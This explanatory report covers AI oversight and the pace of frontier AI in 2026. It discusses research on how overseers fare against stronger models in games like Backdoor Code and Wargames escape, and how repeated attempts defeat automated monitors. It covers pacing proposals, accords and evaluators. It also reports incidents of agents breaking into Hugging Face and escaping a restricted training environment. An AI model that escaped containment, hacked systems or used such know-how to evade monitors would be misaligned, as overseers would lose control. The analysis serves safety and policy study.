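Researchers had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. They rated each model's skill in both roles with the Elo system from chess, under which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. They took ratings of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. They then estimated how much skill in each role rises with general ability, and used the results to predict how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher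 in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

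These predictions already allow for oversight in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. Checking the final system directly succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two equal stages, each succeeds half the time, so both succeed 25 per cent of the time. Four stages raise the figure to 33 per cent, but a fifth lowers it slightly, because every stage has to succeed. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable opponent, adding stages lowers the chance of success.

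Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should choose forms of oversight in which intelligence helps the overseer more than its opponent. In Debate, greater ability helped judges but did not help debaters win. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more than the overseer, because stronger models wrote more hidden functions that worked, though these were no harder to spot.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. They are projections from simple games between models that are now old, and the researchers had to instruct the models to deceive. In the Backdoor Code matches that were played, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Real overseers also have advantages that the games lacked, such as being able to read a model's written reasoning or restrict its permissions.

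More recent results are encouraging. Anthropic's automated check, for example, blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands. But an agent that works for days can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 11 per cent chance of getting through, an agent that makes 20 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the first blocked attempt stops the agent until someone investigates, that chance falls to 11 per cent, because the agent's first attempt has to get through. How well the check protects therefore depends on whether anyone acts on its alerts, and a company that wants the work finished will be tempted to let the agent carry on.

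Mistakes are also harder to test for outside coding, so automated checks may work less well there. Anthropic's result is therefore only limited evidence that AI could supervise AI in a law firm or a ministry.

### When wider use helps control

Waymo's taxis show how wider use can help people control AI. The company deploys its vehicles only in fleets, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*, so it is in a good position to study every failure and take all the cars off the road if necessary. Regulators can suspend its licence, and passengers can still find another way home. Under these conditions, the company learns more as its cars drive more, without the cars becoming much harder to stop. They would become much harder to stop if Waymo were so cheap that a city closed its bus routes and local taxi drivers found other work.

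Far fewer of these conditions hold when agents deal with strangers' agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues point out that no central authority governs such settings. Nobody may therefore be able to see the whole of a failure or stop every agent involved. More use then creates more opportunities for harm, and people may not learn how to prevent it.

People also have to learn from wider use quickly enough. Engels and colleagues offer a simple formula for repeated tests of oversight. If each new generation of AI has a chance p of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control after n generations is (1 − p)^n. If p is 10 per cent, the chance of still having control falls below half after about six and a half generations. That takes six and a half years if a new generation arrives annually, but only about 20 months if one arrives every three months.

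If experience with each generation halved p to 5 per cent, people could expect to keep control for about twice as many generations. But if a developer also released generations twice as often, that control would last hardly any longer in years. Racing therefore weakens the case for learning from use, because it both brings the next generation sooner and leaves less time to study the last one. The formula treats every failure as permanent, but no known incident has been. It is most relevant to systems that people depend on too heavily to switch off.

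## Attempts to agree on a slower pace

If racing leaves people too little time to learn from each generation of AI, companies could agree to go slower. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals who fear a disaster can do this if they can see each other slow down. Between July and the end of November 2026, employees asked for help with slowing down, chief executives endorsed the idea, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, but none of this produced a shared limit on speed.

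### From a letter to an accord

The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

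The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause. The letter was easy to sign because it committed nobody to anything. But it identified a real obstacle, which is that rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down that they can't check.

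Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

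He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second needs government help because, as Amodei acknowledged, some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies that slowed down together could be sued.

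*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Their support mattered because Altman's OpenAI and Musk's xAI compete directly with Anthropic. It was also easy to give, since neither company had to slow down until somebody negotiated the later steps.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, and make sure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them independently, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure that problems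 get fixed.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI, as Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and left open turning the measures into law.

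The signatories already disagreed about the accord. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as having achieved its goal (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The proposals of 30 November

Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI published more detailed plans on the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier developers. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the wording.

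Under this law, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and every frontier developer would have to let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a model's training or release, and also its internal use, which a rule about releases alone would miss.

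Amodei's proposed law would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. During the wait, a company could still use the model for other purposes, such as safety research. Companies have long used AI for routine parts of their research, such as writing code to filter data. The wait is meant to keep them from going as far as letting a model build its successor without any human involvement or understanding.

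OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

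Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But they didn't say where to set the first limit, who would enforce it or what the penalty for breaking it would be, so a company could accept their principles without changing its plans.

| Text | What it would limit | Whom it would bind | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
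| July letter | Nothing yet | Nobody | Nobody yet |
| White House accord | Unsafe practices, but not speed | Six companies, voluntarily | Company staff, outside auditors and a board committee |
| Amodei's proposed law | Risky training, use and release, and how soon new models can help build the next | All US frontier developers | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | How far AI may exceed human ability | Developers that agree to it | Not specified |

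Only the law Amodei proposed would bind a company that didn't want to take part. He outlined it in an essay, and it was not before Congress.

### Why one company's delay achieves so little

Both companies also slowed down on their own. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models after an agent got out of a restricted training environment. Constantin reported that the company says this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted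 the delay.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that supplied several of Gan's inputs, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland, who reported the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low.

The effect is so small partly because Anthropic delayed a training run but didn't stop its research. Suppose a company plans to start a 16-week run every 16 weeks, and each week of research before a run starts adds one point to the resulting model's score. Runs that start in weeks 0, 16 and 32 produce models that score 100, 116 and 132. If the company delays them all by six weeks while its researchers keep working, the models score 106, 122 and 138.

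If a dangerous ability appears at a score of 110, the company reaches it in week 38 instead of week 32. But if the ability appears at 105, the company reaches it in week 22 instead of week 32, because the delayed run starts with better methods. Of every 16 possible scores after the first model's, the company reaches ten of them six weeks later and six of them ten weeks sooner, so the average delay is zero. In practice, some delay would remain, because the company would also wait longer for the new model's help with research.

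Rivals also limit what a company can achieve by slowing down alone. If the leading company stopped all its work, the world would gain at most the time its nearest rival needed to catch up. If any other company stopped, the world might gain no time at all. In Gan's model, where every company adds to the danger, restraint by one company helps slightly more, but still much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

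*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate of three days, because Amodei was describing how much ground a company could lose, while the forecasters were estimating how much time everyone would gain. A company that could fall six weeks behind to give the world three more days has little reason to pause for the world's sake.

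The delay may still have been worthwhile if Anthropic used the time to make its model harder to steal and better aligned. The model could then be less dangerous even if it arrived almost as soon. Investors didn't seem to expect a serious loss either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), though one morning's trading is thin evidence.

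A waiting period has a larger effect than a single delay because it applies to every new generation of models. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about 2 weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which would increase the delays to about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Lifland describes these longer estimates as highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

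OpenAI paused because an agent had escaped, and Anthropic paused to meet a higher standard. Neither offered to stay paused on the condition that the other did too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts when each side knows that if it races, the other will too, so a conditional offer might influence a rival more than a pause that will end whatever the rival does.

### Measuring how fast a rival is going

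A conditional offer works only if each company can tell what the other is doing. Outsiders can see a data centre, but companies use the same chips to serve customers, study safety and develop stronger models. A company could therefore appear to be serving its users while rapidly developing an unreleased model. Even counting the chips used for research would not reveal improvements that let the company do more with each chip.

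Pachocki suggested a measure that would capture some of those improvements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the next two words in a text probabilities of 50 and 12.5 per cent, its perplexity over those words is 4, the same as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Researchers usually record the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

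In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as acknowledging that the results showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thinking shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. He wanted companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

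Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with his own company's results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that loss is useful for research but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it doesn't reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at coding and science. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

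| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that barred models with a loss below 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored higher on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

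Kaplan's second objection is that companies could change their score by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The first objection is a good reason not to use loss alone, but Pachocki hadn't suggested that. The second is harder to answer. Each company currently measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the companies' results improve but not the results themselves. To enforce a common limit, an inspector would have to run the same test on every company's unreleased models. The third objection applies to any limit that covers only one way of making AI more capable, including a limit on the size of training runs.

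Anthropic has proposed combining measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It has also proposed publishing information about what happens inside AI laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

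Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that become more capable without becoming safer. To block such models, officials would have to judge how dangerous a model was, and the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about that. A cap on computing power would be easier to check, though inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing.

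### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem by seeing what a company can't safely show its rivals. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them similar access to its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like the three above. OpenAI's pilot, announced in November, involves four outside organisations. METR works with both companies, so one evaluator can now examine two rivals from the inside.

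It is less clear how much evaluators can tell everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the removal, as it had the right to do.

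Anthropic's reason is understandable, but it shows how competition makes verification harder, because rivals may be able to use the best evidence of a company's pace to speed up their own work. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting only whether a company had kept to an agreed limit. The limit would have to be clear enough for them to answer yes or no, and METR's assessment suggests this could be difficult. Much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine it.

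Karpf doubts that such evaluators can be independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. If the AI industry pays them as much as its own staff, they depend on its money, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are inspecting. He thinks the arrangement is less like bank supervision than like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before an enormous fraud came to light.

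Amodei's November proposal would address part of this problem. If the law required every frontier developer to admit evaluators, a company couldn't revoke their access for writing something unwelcome. METR also published how much Anthropic had removed, which is a modest sign of independence. But a right of access wouldn't stop evaluators from hoping for a job. The government could reduce that problem by charging companies a fee and paying the evaluators itself, as some bank regulators do with their examiners.

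### Whose interests does a slower pace serve?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". According to Axios, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Large companies can sometimes benefit from expensive rules because smaller rivals find them harder to afford. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

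Karpf made a similar charge in September, writing that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could preserve its lead. Sacks welcomed an accord under which the companies police themselves, but Karpf thinks governments shouldn't allow that and wants regulators to be much more aggressive. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is therefore not in itself an argument for leaving AI companies alone.

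Some details of the November plan also fit the charge poorly. The waiting period would mainly restrict companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. A company seeking protection from regulation might also want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws. But according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas and says that obeying the new law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. Testing costs could still fall hardest on newcomers, but lawmakers could limit that by exempting companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

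The other main objection is that restraint helps China. Bessent, for example, claims that America can't pause because the Chinese won't. Amodei partly agrees. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But in Mowshowitz's summary, he replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills, at least some of which would tighten controls on advanced chips.

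Whether the American lead is long enough depends on how much time safety needs. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The 60 to 90 day waiting period, which might delay the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, would fit within that. The extra year or two he hoped for in September would not, unless chip controls slowed China as well or China agreed to slow down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than any plausible American lead.

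He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The plan's weakness is that the United States would have to judge China's progress accurately without evaluators in Chinese laboratories, while its own companies were paused. Tighter chip controls might make China less willing to admit evaluators.

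So far the two governments have taken a much smaller step. In September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the plan. A hotline could help each government learn about the other's accidents, but not how fast the other was developing AI.
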